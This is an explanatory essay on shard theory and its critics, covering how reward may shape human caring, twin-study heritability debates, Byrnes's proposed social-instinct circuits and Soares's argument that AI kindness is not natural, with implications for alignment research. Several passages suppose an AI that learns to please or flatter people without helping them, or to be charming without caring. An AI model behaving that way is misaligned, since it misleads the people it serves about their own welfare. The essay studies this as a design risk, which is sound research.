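### A baby and a juice pouch

Pope and Turner set out the theory in September 2022, in "The shard theory of human values". It makes three assumptions about the brain:

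1. Most of the cortex starts out close to random, so people learn most of their mental skills and concepts after birth.
2. The brain learns by prediction. It keeps guessing what it will see, hear and feel next and corrects itself when it is wrong, which builds a world model without any need for reward.
3. The brain also learns from the rewards that its inborn circuits give.

They suspected that the brain's basic method of credit assignment is crude but that people get better at it as they grow up. Turner later said the first assumption wasn't essential to the mechanism, though it was important to his picture of how people work. Of the assumptions, Miller attacked this one most directly, with evidence that many human values are heritable.

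The main example is a baby who drinks from a juice pouch. The sugar on her tongue triggers reward, which makes her more likely to grab the next pouch she sees.

Some weeks later, the pouch is behind her. Her world model now includes things she can't see, and she happens to turn around, sees it, grabs it and drinks. The reward strengthens her tendency to turn around when she believes there is juice behind her. Later, she can work out that the juice is probably in the kitchen and go there. She now has a collection of habits and plans that become active when juice seems available, and they all depend on her idea of what juice is and where it might be.

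Pope and Turner called such a collection a shard, a learned influence on decisions that is active in situations like those in which it was rewarded. A person has many shards. The same baby may have one for juice and another for playing with adults, and she may waver between them if her uncle walks in while she is reaching for the pouch. Shards also affect what she thinks about. If remembering juice at the right moment has often led to a drink, the juice shard will make her more likely to remember it.

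### Why people don't seek reward as such

Pope and Turner thought the baby learns to want juice itself, rather than learning to want reward and seeing juice as a way to get it. When the reward arrived, she had been thinking about the pouch and reaching for it. She didn't know that her brain contained a reward signal, so she had no thought about the signal for the reward to strengthen. By the time she is old enough to learn about reward circuitry, she already wants juice, her friends and many other things, and she judges new plans by those wants.

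This explains why most people would turn down the button in Pope's earlier example, which floods their brain with reward but kills someone they love. The part of them that considers the offer cares about the person, and a strong reward signal doesn't make up for the loss. A commenter on a later summary of the theory gave a more ordinary example. He doesn't want cocaine because he knows he would become addicted and doesn't want to be an addict. He has avoided it all his life, so it has never changed what he wants.

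The theory doesn't predict that people are safe from such things once they try them. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, retells the story of rats that could press a lever to stimulate the reward system in their own brains. They pressed it until they were exhausted and ignored food even when they were starving. Pope and Turner can easily explain this, since each burst of reward strengthened the rats' tendency to press the lever. Addiction works in a similar way, and another commenter objected that humans are exceptionally prone to it.

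The claim is only that reward doesn't automatically become the goal. This matters for caring, because a person who helped others only to get a pleasant signal in her own brain would be using them as a means to that signal. If Pope and Turner are right, reward can produce a desire for something other than reward. But whether that desire is for another person's welfare depends on what the reward strengthens.

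### From smiles to children

To extend their account from wanting juice to caring about people, Pope and Turner suggested that genes might encode a crude detector that triggers reward at the sight of a smile. They offered this as a possible mechanism, not as established brain anatomy.

According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, seeing a friend smile then brings a reward. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. With enough repetition, a friendship shard forms. Turner noticed that he was keener to make plans with friends when he was already with them, as the theory predicts, because the earlier rewards had come in their company.

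Concern for children could grow in the same way. A boy sees his little sister crying because her toy is under the sofa, fetches it, and gets a smile. The reward strengthens his tendency to notice that she is upset, work out why, and help. Over the years he helps cousins, classmates and eventually his own children. Each time, a child needs something, and his concern comes to depend on that need, much as the baby's grabbing came to depend on her idea of juice.

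Pope and Turner used shard theory to explain a puzzle from the philosopher Peter Singer. Almost anyone would ruin a good pair of shoes to pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond, but far fewer people would give the price of the shoes to save a child in another country, although the two children's lives matter equally. Shard theory predicts this difference because people's concern developed in situations where the child was in front of them, and it is most active in situations like those. The difference would be surprising if people had a single fixed value for a child's life.

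The pond case has other explanations. A donor can't be sure that the money will save anyone, and may think that somebody else will give. Evolution could also have favoured people who helped those nearby, who were more likely to be relatives or to return the favour. The pond case doesn't show which explanation is right, but it fits the theory, and most of the other explanations can't also account for why Turner was keener to see his friends when they were already in the room.

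### A toy calculation

A little arithmetic illustrates the idea. The numbers are invented, but the rule simplifies one that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 for how animals learn from cues.

Suppose two cues are present whenever you help a child: the child is in need, and the child is in sight. Each cue has a weight, *w*, which measures how strongly it pulls you toward helping. After each occasion, the weight of every cue that was present changes as follows:

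*w* ← *w* + *a*(*r* − total)

Here *r* is the reward, *a* is the learning rate, and the total is the sum of the weights of all the cues present. If the reward is larger than the total, the weights go up. When the two are equal, learning stops.

Let both weights start at 0, with *r* = 1 and *a* = 0.1. After the first occasion each weight is 0.1, for a total of 0.2. The second occasion therefore adds 0.1 × 0.8 to each weight, bringing it to 0.18, and the third brings it to 0.244. Each weight eventually settles at 0.5. A needy child in front of you then has a pull of 1, but an equally needy child who is out of sight has a pull of only 0.5. This happens even though you never learned that distant children matter less, because the cues always came together and the learning rule could not separate their effects.

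The result changes with the learner's experience:

| What the learner meets | Weight of "in sight" | Weight of "in need" | Pull of an unseen child in need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues always together, equal learning rates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both always together, "in sight" learned three times as fast | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Also many visible children who need nothing, with a reward of 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
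| The same, but with no reward from children who need nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the learner has seen many children who needed nothing and gave no reward, so he learns that need is what counts. He will care just as much about a child he can't see. This is encouraging for training an AI to care about people in general, because engineers have far more control over its examples than parents have over a child's. It also means the theory predicts neglect of distant children only in people whose experience never separated the two cues, or separated them in an unhelpful way.

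The same arithmetic gives a much less encouraging result for smiles. Suppose the two cues are "this will make the child smile" and "this will make the child better off". If they always occur together, each again gets half the weight. But in real life they often occur separately. A third biscuit before dinner makes the child smile but does her no good, while a vaccination does her good but makes her cry. If a smile detector is the only source of reward, the biscuit gives a reward of 1 and the vaccination gives 0. The weight of the smile cue then rises to 1 and the weight of the welfare cue falls to 0.

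More varied experience therefore makes this problem worse. It helped the learner separate need from sight, but here it teaches him to please children and ignore what is good for them. An AI that learned from people's approval could similarly learn to please them whether or not it was helping.

Yet parents do take their children to be vaccinated, so the toy rule must leave out something important. One possibility is that people have other inborn rewards, such as relief when a child stops crying or seems well. Another is that a parent's existing concern shapes what she does next. If she already cares about her daughter's health, she will plan the vaccination, explain it and bring a sticker for afterwards, so the visit may still end in a smile. Shard theorists would favour the second explanation, because they expect early shards to influence later experiences. But that explanation assumes the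 parent already cared about the child's health, and doesn't explain how this concern became stronger than the desire for smiles.

### What the theory left out

Pope and Turner acknowledged that they couldn't yet explain embarrassment, imitation, culture or moral reasoning, all of which affect how people treat each other. Embarrassment is hard for them to explain because it seems to depend on what other people think of you. You can blush alone at something you said years ago, when there is no face in view for a crude detector to respond to.

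Imitation and culture raise a different problem. ErisApprentice points out that people start copying others as babies, and that most of the ideas behind our long-term plans probably come from what others tell or show us. A child can learn from a bedtime story that it is wrong to be cruel to animals, without ever having been rewarded for being kind to one. Defenders could answer that the child had earlier been rewarded for pleasing her parents or listening to stories, but then the story, rather than those rewards, would explain most of what she learned.

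Moral reasoning may be the hardest of the four to explain. Some people read Singer's argument about the pond and start giving a tenth of their income to strangers they will never meet. Few of them are likely to have received many smiles for it. They seem to notice that two of their reactions conflict and to change one of them, a process the toy calculation does not include.

Pope and Turner also acknowledged a pigeon experiment that seemed to contradict their view, although the evidence from pigeons is hard to interpret either way. They wanted to explain biases such as the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to stick with a choice because you have already put a lot into it. Turner thought genes couldn't detect a sunk cost, so the bias would have to be learned. Fujimaki and Sakagami (2016), in *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, gave pigeons choices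 between coloured lights that required more or less work. In training, the birds sometimes got a reward after putting work into the harder option but never after putting work into the easier one. As the title suggests, the study attributes the fallacy to a history of hard work being rewarded. That supports the idea that a bias can come from experience, but the study covers only one bias, in pigeons.

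### Later assessments

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, condensed the theory into nine theses in December 2022. Soares disagreed with much of the theory but liked the summary enough to offer him $3,000 for it. Chan admired the project's ambition and agreed that researchers should study in more detail how rewards shape a mind. But he complained that nobody had a precise definition of a shard, or a procedure for finding one in a network or in himself. He wanted a more formal version of the theory, experiments on small networks, and more attention to existing psychology, neuroscience and genetics. He also suspected he was sceptical partly because the theory didn't match his inner experience.

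The missing definition is a serious weakness. If a shard is any learned influence that depends on the situation, then people have shards, but the theory rules out very little. It can explain why someone helps the child in the pond by naming a shard that responds to visible children, and why someone gives to charity by naming one that responds to arguments. To test the theory, you would have to predict which shards a particular upbringing will produce.

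Chan had also asked for opinions from people who knew more about the brain. ErisApprentice, who had just finished a degree in cognitive science, responded in June 2024 by going through the theses one by one. The theory explains conditioning well, the kind of learning that led Pavlov's dogs to salivate at the sound of a metronome. In one experiment the review describes, people searched for coloured circles, and some colours earned them money. Those colours kept drawing their attention afterwards, most of all in the people who released the most dopamine, a chemical in the brain's reward system. This is close to what Pope and Turner would expect.

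However, conditioning is only one way that people learn. ErisApprentice thought that the theory neglects conscious planning and people's ability to direct their own attention. For example, you may start reaching for a juice box in the office fridge and then stop because you realize it belongs to a colleague who would be upset. ErisApprentice also questioned whether the baby needs an idea of juice at all, since people can learn to reach for something without forming a concept of it. This matters more for caring than for juice, because a habit of comforting people who cry could develop without any concept of their welfare, and that would not be caring in the full sense.

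ErisApprentice argued that a dog with a person's experiences would still have different values, and so that the structure of the brain matters more than shard theorists allow. A reader replied in the comments that the theory already allows for differences between brains, through the rewards they give and what they can learn. A person with a dog's brain might never learn to read, and so might never come to value reading. This defence is reasonable, but it concedes a lot, because if experiences can produce human values only when the rewards and abilities are right, then an upbringing alone won't produce them.

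Someone who had spent 23 years in computational neuroscience, much of it on the reward system, also replied to the review. He thought shard theory was right about how artificial networks learn from reward but wrong about how people do. He argued that people also set explicit goals and think about what drives them, and that a mind that does this well enough might work out what reward is and start to pursue it. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a later forum discussion about AIs that write out their reasoning, one respondent called the theory "dangerously incomplete" for much the same reason. The respondent thought it described animals better than adult humans, and current AI systems better than future ones.

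Others doubted that the theory was new. One reviewer on LessWrong wrote that most of its claims were true or nearly so, but that almost none of the true ones were original and the original ones, including information inaccessibility, were confused. Turner found this kind of response demoralizing, especially from people he felt hadn't understood the theory. He later wrote that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material. He had not yet confirmed some of his basic suspicions by experiment, so he stopped writing theory and began looking for shards in artificial networks.

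## How much of human caring is inborn

In October 2022, Geoffrey Miller attacked the first assumption of shard theory, that most of the cortex starts out close to random. He argued that this assumption made shard theory a relatively "Blank Slate" theory, in which people start life with very little and learn nearly everything else. He objected that Pope and Turner gave people only a few crude rewards, the same for everybody, and left upbringing and culture to explain why people's values differ. He didn't accuse them of believing in a completely blank slate, and pointed out that even the strictest behaviourists of the last century accepted that sugar is rewarding from birth.

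Miller's evidence was heritability, the share of variation in a trait among people that is associated with genetic differences. He reported moderate heritability for political, religious and moral attitudes, and for personality traits such as agreeableness, which he took to reflect how much someone values friendliness and compassion. He also reported that growing up in the same home does surprisingly little to make people alike, and that heritability often rises as children get older. He thought shard theory predicted that heritability would fall with age, because genes would set up the rewards before birth and experience would shape values from then on.

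### Fifty years of twins

Miller relied heavily on *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015), which pooled nearly every twin study of complex traits published between 1958 and 2012. It covered 17,804 traits from 2,748 papers. Its total of 14,558,903 twin pairs counts the same twins again for each trait that a paper measured, and without the repeats there are about 2.2 million pairs.

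Twin studies compare two kinds of twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds share their homes to the same degree, then any extra resemblance between identical twins should come from their extra genes. Write *h*² for heritability and *c*² for the effect of the shared home. The simplest model then gives:

- correlation between identical twins = *h*² + *c*²
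- correlation between fraternal twins = ½*h*² + *c*²

Across all traits, the correlations averaged 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability (*h*²) of 0.60, which leaves 0.04 of the identical-twin correlation for the shared home. The papers' own estimates averaged 0.49 for heritability and 0.17 for the shared home. Polderman and colleagues attributed the gap to how twin researchers choose their models. Twin data can't estimate shared-home effects and interactions between genes at once, so researchers look at their correlations first and then choose a model with one or the other, which can lower the reported heritability.

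Miller quoted the 0.49 correctly. He called the effect of the shared home typically negligible, which fits the 0.04 better than the 0.17. But neither figure best suits this dispute, because the average covers everything from eyesight to tobacco use. Social values had some of the lowest heritabilities of any trait group, with a reported shared-home effect of 0.27. Religion and spirituality also showed signs of a substantial effect of the home.

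The rise in heritability with age is much less general than Miller suggested. It is well established for intelligence, and he cited a review that put the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. He also cited a study of helpful behaviour between the ages of two and seven, in which heritability rose and the effect of the shared home shrank. But across all the traits that Polderman and colleagues pooled, both heritability and the effect of the shared home fell after adolescence.

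Some of the evidence concerns traits closer to caring. Miller put the heritability of the main personality traits, including agreeableness, at about 40%. Conduct disorders, which involve persistent aggression and rule-breaking in young people, fit his case less well, because Polderman and colleagues found signs that the shared home has a substantial effect on them, as they did for religion.

Estimates for personality also depend on the kind of study. *Heritability of personality*, a meta-analysis, found an average of 0.47 in twin studies but 0.22 in studies of families and adopted children. Byrnes (2025), in *Heritability*, attributes most such gaps to combinations of genes. Identical twins share every combination, while fraternal twins share only about a quarter of the two-gene combinations. If personality depends on combinations, identical twins will be far more alike than fraternal twins.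 The simple calculation will then overstate how much each gene adds by itself and understate the effect of the home, sometimes producing an estimate below zero.

### What heritability leaves open

Pope was surprised that anyone had read shard theory as a blank-slate theory. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a given trait, including values, which is almost exactly Miller's figure. He said the theory limits how genes can influence values, because genes can't locate learned concepts in a brain, but implies little about how strong that influence is. It probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism.

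Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable. Our ancestors probably had no need for algebra, so he doubted that genes specify any brain circuitry for it. He suggested that they might instead affect how fast certain areas of the brain learn. A commenter made the same point about skill at basketball, which probably runs in families because height does.

Other commenters objected that heritability doesn't measure how much of a trait is inborn. Nearly everyone is born with two feet because of their genes, but most people who are missing one lost it in an accident, so the number of feet has a heritability close to zero. Byrnes notes that divorce is heritable, though nobody thinks that genes contain instructions for it. In *The heritability fallacy*, Moore and Shenk (2016) call the term "one of the most misleading in the history of science". They argue that heritability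 doesn't reveal what causes a trait, or how much genes contribute to its development.

Suppose we could score people's concern for children from 0 to 100, and everyone has the same inborn reward for seeing a child comforted. The average adult scores 50, but everyone would score 0 without the reward. Concern for children then depends entirely on an inborn reward, but the reward adds nothing to heritability because nobody differs in it. If the differences in people's scores come from luck, the heritability is 0.

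Now let the strength of the reward vary slightly with people's genes, by around 5%. A girl who enjoys comforting children a bit more than her classmates will do it a bit more often. She gets better at it, offers to babysit, makes friends who like children too, and perhaps becomes a teacher. A small difference in reward has grown into a large difference in what she cares about, and she has learned all of it. Heritability is the variance that goes with genes divided by the total variance, and a variance is the square of a spread:

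| Age | Spread due to the inherited difference in reward | Spread due to luck | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 points | 6 points | 4 ÷ (4 + 36) = 0.10 |
| 30 | 8 points | 6 points | 64 ÷ (64 + 36) = 0.64 |

Byrnes answered Miller's argument about age by imagining a girl whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing to her, though he admitted he had no idea what kind of reward could do that. In a sheltered childhood she never hears such ideas. By adulthood she has read more and met more people, so she has probably come across them and liked them. In his account, her genes and the reward are the same at both ages, and heritability rises because she has had 25 more years to find out what she likes.

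The evidence about homes has a similar problem. Most of these studies compare ordinary homes in rich countries, and one commenter noted that they nearly always compare people within a single culture. Suppose a child needs at least one affectionate adult to become a caring person. Nearly every child in the studies has one, so affection will seem to make hardly any difference, just as the universal reward did. The small effect of the home suggests that parents' choice of school may matter less than they fear. But it doesn't show that training an AI won't matter, because the ways of training one differ far more than the homes in these studies do.

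Miller also pointed to brain scans of twins, which suggest that genes influence wiring throughout the cortex. Byrnes replied that the details of the cortex could still be random even if its layout is not. Genes may determine which areas connect to each other, and so which patterns each area tends to learn, but the learning would still come from experience. Similarly, engineers decide how the layers of an image-recognition network connect, and training sets the numbers inside them.

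Miller's figures are therefore compatible with shard theory, and with nearly any other theory in which genes affect what people find rewarding. A heritability of 0.5 could come from one smile detector that is stronger in some people than in others, or from fifty specialized circuits. Twin studies don't show how many circuits there are, so they don't settle how much an engineer would have to build into an AI. Miller did have good reasons to expect many circuits, but they came from the study of animal behaviour.

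### Inborn drives and learned desires

Byrnes has tried to work out what the circuits are. Much of shard theory's picture of the brain came from him, as Turner acknowledged, but Byrnes thinks the theory makes the inborn part sound too simple. He told Miller that he likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and perhaps 5,000 other things. He doesn't have a gene for each of them. He learned to like them, with help from inborn rewards related to taste, beauty and company.

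He guessed that describing those rewards would take thousands of lines of something like computer code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. An engineer could manage a program of a few thousand lines, but it would be much longer than a smile detector, and nobody has the code.

He thinks some of the lines are innate social drives, meaning inborn rewards or reactions that concern other people. He thinks people learn whom to care about and how to help them, but wouldn't come to care at all without these drives. His main evidence that someone can lack them is psychopathy, a condition in which people feel little guilt or compassion. In *Response to nostalgebraist*, a reply to a pseudonymous blogger, Byrnes (2024) calls high-functioning "sociopaths" close to proof that a mind can be very capable without any inborn feeling of friendship or compassion. He has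 known two well, one of whom became head of research at a major university.

Sociopaths learn languages, pass exams and understand other people well enough to manipulate them. Most must have grown up among people who expected them to be kind, though bad childhoods may explain some cases. Byrnes adds that appeals to do the right thing don't work on them and mostly teach them to exploit others better, though he is relying on his memory of a popular book.

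Psychopathy is good evidence that intelligence isn't enough to make someone care, and some evidence that a decent upbringing isn't enough either. It is weaker evidence against Pope and Turner, who never claimed that either was enough. On their account, a boy who got no reward from other people's smiles would also grow up without caring. Psychopathy suggests that some inborn social reward is necessary, but it can't show whether that reward is a simple detector or something much more complex.

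### From a face to a friend's feelings

Byrnes had been stuck since 2019 on how genes could reward someone for another person's happiness. In April 2022, in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he gave examples of what such an instinct might look like, intended to guide researchers rather than serve as a finished theory. He proposed a fuller answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024), which divides the brain into parts that learn, such as the cortex, and older parts, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genes specify particular circuits and rewards originate.

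Suppose Maya is walking past a café and sees her friend Dan looking miserable. According to Byrnes, roughly this happens:

1. **Her brain detects a person.** Inborn circuits respond to simple signs of a human being, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They all switch on one signal, which means in effect "I am thinking about a person".
2. **Learning extends the signal.** Other parts of her brain have learned to predict when the signal will come on, and their prediction can switch it on. It therefore also works when she only hears Dan's name. In the same way, someone who is afraid of spiders will tense up on being told there is one behind her.
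3. **Her attention moves to Dan.** A reflex turns her eyes and her thoughts towards him. Her brain then connects its reactions with Dan, and not with the shopping list she had been going over.
4. **Her brain reads his feelings.** For a fraction of a second the signal makes her brain ignore the state of her own body. Any feeling that is active in her mind at that moment is one she associates with Dan. A part of her brain that learned from her own pleasure and pain now reports "displeasure", and because the signal is on, her brain treats the displeasure as his.
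5. **Her brain turns his feeling into a reward.** An inborn setting records whether Dan is a friend or an enemy. If he is a friend, his displeasure is unpleasant for her and his pleasure is rewarding. If he is an enemy, it's the other way round. Her level of arousal, meaning how alert and keyed up the encounter makes her, sets the strength of the effect.

Byrnes draws this as a circuit diagram, but the last step amounts to a short multiplication:

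reward = friendship × arousal × the other person's apparent pleasure

Friendship can be scored from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and apparent pleasure from −1 to 1. If Dan is a friend (1), the meeting is moderately important to Maya (0.5) and he looks miserable (−1), her reward is −0.5. She feels bad, and cheering him up will bring relief. If he were an enemy, her reward would be +0.5, which is the pleasure people take in a rival's bad luck. If he were a friend but she hardly noticed him (0.1), her reward would be only −0.1.

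Genes can't specify in advance where Maya's brain will store the idea that Dan has lost his job. The fourth step gets around this by translating the idea into her own feelings, which the older parts of her brain can already recognize. This gives caring a better target than a smile detector would, because the circuit wouldn't register a forced smile as happiness if Maya knew that Dan was unhappy.

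### Why the same circuit makes people want approval

Byrnes had earlier assumed that wanting people to like you was a separate drive. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he derives it from the same circuit alone. The circuit reacts most strongly when someone turns to you, looks you in the eye or says your name, and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about you. So Maya tends to get the reward when Dan is both pleased and thinking about her, and she learns to want him to be pleased with her.

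Byrnes thinks a person can be high in compassion and low in the wish for approval, or the reverse, even if one circuit produces both. He attributes the difference to what usually sets the circuit off. Someone who reacts only to strong signals, such as direct eye contact, will get most of her social rewards while others are paying attention to her, and will mainly learn to want approval. Someone who also reacts to weaker signals, such as a stranger's voice across the room, will learn more compassion. He predicted that thrill-seekers would care more about status than compassion, but said he hadn't checked.

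In *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) he sorted the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person isn't thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to be happy with you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: you enjoy their suffering | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

Only sympathy is directly about another person's welfare, and on its own it often leads to bad behaviour. If a friend's pain hurts you, you can stop the hurt by helping, but you can also look away, or decide that he is exaggerating or brought it on himself. Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why people don't always escape the hurt in these ways. Part of his answer is that people want approval, and like to imagine others admiring their compassion. Approval would also explain why people often feel better after helping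 than they did before they noticed the problem, since sympathy alone should only return them to how they felt before.

If this is right, much ordinary human kindness depends on a drive that isn't caring in the full sense. Byrnes also blames this drive when people take credit for others' work, hide bad news and flatter the boss. An AI with a strong wish for approval and little sympathy could be charming without caring what happened to anyone.

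### How much of this anyone has confirmed

Byrnes is very sure that inborn circuits detect other people and that learning extends their reach. He feels fairly good about his account of how people read another's feelings, but he calls his proposed circuits for compassion and approval speculative and "oversimplified at best". As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that record whether someone is a friend or an enemy. The latest version (2026) is still titled *Neuroscience of human social instincts: a sketch*.

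Experiments on rats give Byrnes some support. In one he cites, rats freed other rats from restraints, but only if they felt friendly towards them. He concedes that rats may do this for a simpler reason, such as an inborn liking for the sounds of a contented rat. A better test would be to find the circuit that detects faces, trace where its signals go and examine each destination. Researchers would have to do most of this in animals, whose circuits may differ from ours.

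The theory offers an explanation of psychopathy. Byrnes suspects that sociopaths of the cold, calculating type have unusually low arousal. In the formula, arousal multiplies the social rewards but not most others, so setting it close to zero removes both sympathy and the wish for approval. Such a person would be as hungry as anyone else at lunchtime but almost unmoved by a friend's tears. However, nobody has yet measured the parts of this formula in a brain.

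### What a designer would have to write

If inborn rewards are much of the reason people care, somebody has to choose the rewards for a machine that is meant to be kind. Parents never face this task because their children are born with theirs. The problem would remain even if most of Byrnes's proposal were wrong. Yudkowsky made a similar point with his story of the stolen lever, but Byrnes has gone further by trying to describe the underlying mechanism.

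Byrnes does see some advantages for engineers. Parents can't see a child's thoughts, let alone trigger a reward in the child's brain at exactly the right one. An AI's designers choose its reward, and with good enough tools for reading its thoughts, they might reward real concern and not just polite behaviour. Byrnes told Miller that designers with perfect skill at this would probably get an aligned AI. Nobody has that skill, and without it a loving upbringing would show the machine plenty of kindness without giving it a reason to want to be kind. In *Response to nostalgebraist* he concludes that we should not expect kindness from an AI unless something in its code or training would produce it. He is concerned more with future systems that learn from reward much as brains do than with today's language models, which learn first from human writing.

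A designer who copied the human drives would also have to make choices that evolution made without regard for anyone's safety. Human sympathy is stronger for friends and important people, and people can feel it for teddy bears but not for slaves. Because it responds to how someone seems to feel now, it can lead a parent to give a child a biscuit before dinner or avoid having her vaccinated. People can partly overcome this focus on the present because thoughts can also be rewarding, so a mother at the clinic may take comfort from picturing her daughter healthy next winter. The designer would have to make sure that thoughts could reward the machine in the same way, and that it didn't learn to picture everyone healthy instead of helping them.

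Designers could remove spite by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend". Byrnes thinks this might work, since an AI could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. But the circuit works by comparing other people's feelings with one's own, so a machine that had never felt spite might fail to recognize it in others. Byrnes therefore thinks designers may have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

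## Whether a different kind of mind would learn kindness from the same training

Even if engineers found a good set of rewards, an AI might learn something different from them than a child would, because its mind works differently. *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares's post of October 2022, argues this through four propositions. The first three are about whether an AI would become kind at all, and the fourth is that it might discard its kindness once it reflects on its values. Soares put much of this in terms of human ancestry, which Pope and Turner had set aside, so each proposition needs restating before it counts against their argument.

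### Other ways to earn the same reward

A reputation for honesty could have won our ancestors allies just as kindness did. Soares gives two other substitutes for kindness. An ancestor's intentions could have been so easy to read that nobody feared a trick, or allies could merge completely on the spot, which people can't do but two computer programs perhaps could.

This claim is about ancestors, so it doesn't affect the argument from childhood, but a very similar claim applies within a single lifetime. If trainers reward an AI for cooperating, the reward strengthens whatever led to the cooperation, which might be concern for the other party or just a habit of keeping agreements. Similarly, one boy shares his crayons because he likes the girl next to him, and another because it keeps the teacher happy.

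Soares mentions, in the optimists' favour, that sociopaths haven't taken over the human population. People are fairly good at spotting someone who wants a deal but doesn't care about them, and those who don't care do worse as a result. That gives real concern an advantage over the substitutes, but only where others can tell the difference, and developers still can't reliably read an AI's motives.

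### Five questions about kindness

The second proposition is that human kindness depends on many details that could have turned out differently. Soares asks how far you adopt another person's goals, how long your patience lasts, and how you guard against fakers. He also asks which kinds of cheating you notice, and what separates tolerating someone from being friends with them. If each of these five questions had only three possible answers, there would be 243 versions of kindness. Soares expects that a very different mind would settle on a version people wouldn't recognize as kind. For example, power corrupts people in familiar ways, but a slightly different sort of power might corrupt an AI, and nobody would know to watch for it.

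Turner replied that human kindness is contingent but not unnatural. The distinction matters because the number of possible versions is less important than how many of them are acceptable. An engineer who misses the human version is much more likely to get an acceptable one if 200 of the 243 are good enough to live with than if only three are. Soares gives reasons to think the versions differ, but he doesn't estimate how many are acceptable.

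Someone who had reviewed most of the shard theory posts agreed that kindness won't appear by default, but thought training could still produce it. By Pope's screening-off argument, an engineer can study the minds people have now and ignore their ancestors. The reviewer didn't want to copy the everyday niceness of 2022 anyway, and worried much more about getting an AI to care about anyone at all.

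The part of the second proposition about ancestry does not apply when the comparison is with childhood, but the settings still need a source. In people, some seem to come from inborn reactions and some from upbringing, since families and cultures teach different rules about whom to trust and how long to put up with them. An AI that has read an enormous amount of human writing will know these rules in detail, which gives it a better start than the alien minds Soares had in mind, but it could know the rules without wanting to follow them.

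### Feeling someone else's pain

The third proposition is about the learner itself, so moving from evolution to childhood doesn't weaken it. Soares finds it plausible that people model one another with the same mental machinery they use to model themselves. This would be efficient, since other people's minds work much like your own. It would also make empathy easy to learn, because your model of a friend's pain would already be in a form that your own pain circuits could respond to.

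An AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain, and several unconnected parts of it might serve the functions that pain serves in people. It might also represent humans very differently from how it represents itself. In that case, the training that teaches a child empathy might teach the AI only to predict what people will do. Soares doesn't insist on this account of empathy, but uses it to illustrate a more general claim, that different minds can respond very differently to the same rewards. He compares overlooking this to the mistake that someone who had only ever travelled by horse might make in expecting all good vehicles to taste nice when cooked.

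The reviewer concluded that if caring depends on modelling others with the circuits you use for yourself, engineers have to build AIs that do so. The reviewer expected AI research to move in that direction anyway, because learning systems tend to take shortcuts. *EMOTE* (2024) describes a program deliberately built to do this, which works out what another agent values by comparing it with what the program itself values. In its example, one agent's attraction to green balls corresponds to another's attraction to red ones. But understanding what another agent values does not by itself give the program a reason to help that agent.

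### Ev and her humans

In 2023 Byrnes argued for a related worry without relying on natural selection. Soares had written that AIs would come to care about things that correlate with the training signal "in weird and specific ways", and gave the human love of ice cream as an example. A critic objected that people like ice cream because eating it rewards them, which makes the outcome look much less strange. Byrnes didn't find the comparison with evolution useful here either, but he thought Soares's expectation was plausible and that human learning was enough to support it.

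He imagined a designer called Ev, who creates the first humans on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm, then chooses their inborn rewards for sensible reasons. She makes injuries hurt so that people will avoid them, and she makes sweet food pleasant, especially when they are hungry. She tests her humans on the savannah, adjusts a few things, and then stops intervening.

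If Ev came back today, much of what people care about would surprise her. Some avoid walking under ladders, or worry about where Jupiter is in the sky. Others dislike the appetite she gave them and take Ozempic to reduce it. She made people enjoy exploring so that they would learn their surroundings, and now they explore imaginary worlds on a screen at home. In Byrnes's comparison, Ev stands for AI programmers, a human lifetime of learning stands for training, and the 100,000 years stand for a time when AIs act on their own and invent new technology.

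This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Pope's change of comparison removes the worry about strange by-products. Unlike natural selection, Ev can see what she is doing, and she picks every reward herself, but she still can't foresee what her humans will want. They won't necessarily want something terrible. Ev would probably be puzzled by tattoos but have little reason to object to them, whereas contraception would be a disaster by her standards.

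The thought experiment also makes Ev's job harder than a programmer's in two ways. First, she leaves for about 4,000 generations while people build on earlier generations' inventions, so some of the strangeness comes from accumulated culture rather than from how any one mind learned. A developer can test an AI after each round of training and adjust the next round, at least until AIs act without supervision. Second, Ev, like natural selection, was aiming at a concept her humans lacked, whereas an AI trained on human writing already has a concept of people's welfare.

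### Copying what the brain does

If an AI's makeup matters as much as Soares thought, one response is to find out how the brain produces kindness and build that into the AI. Cameron Berg, an alignment researcher with a background in cognitive science, proposed this in 2022. He noticed that many safety plans depend on a human judge. In one, two AIs debate a question and a person decides who won. We would trust most people with this job but not a psychopath, so Berg concluded that we are trusting particular processes in the judge's brain. He wanted to describe those processes mathematically and then put a refined version into an AI.

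Berg's plan requires the AI to learn by something like reinforcement, as people partly do, and the processes borrowed from people to keep working in a much more intelligent mind. His evidence was that intelligence does not meaningfully correlate with helpfulness among people, although a few studies find a weak positive correlation. A commenter replied that people differ too little in intelligence for this to show much. Berg also doubted that engineers could copy love alone, because a mind that truly loves its neighbour may also have to be able to hate whoever kills him.

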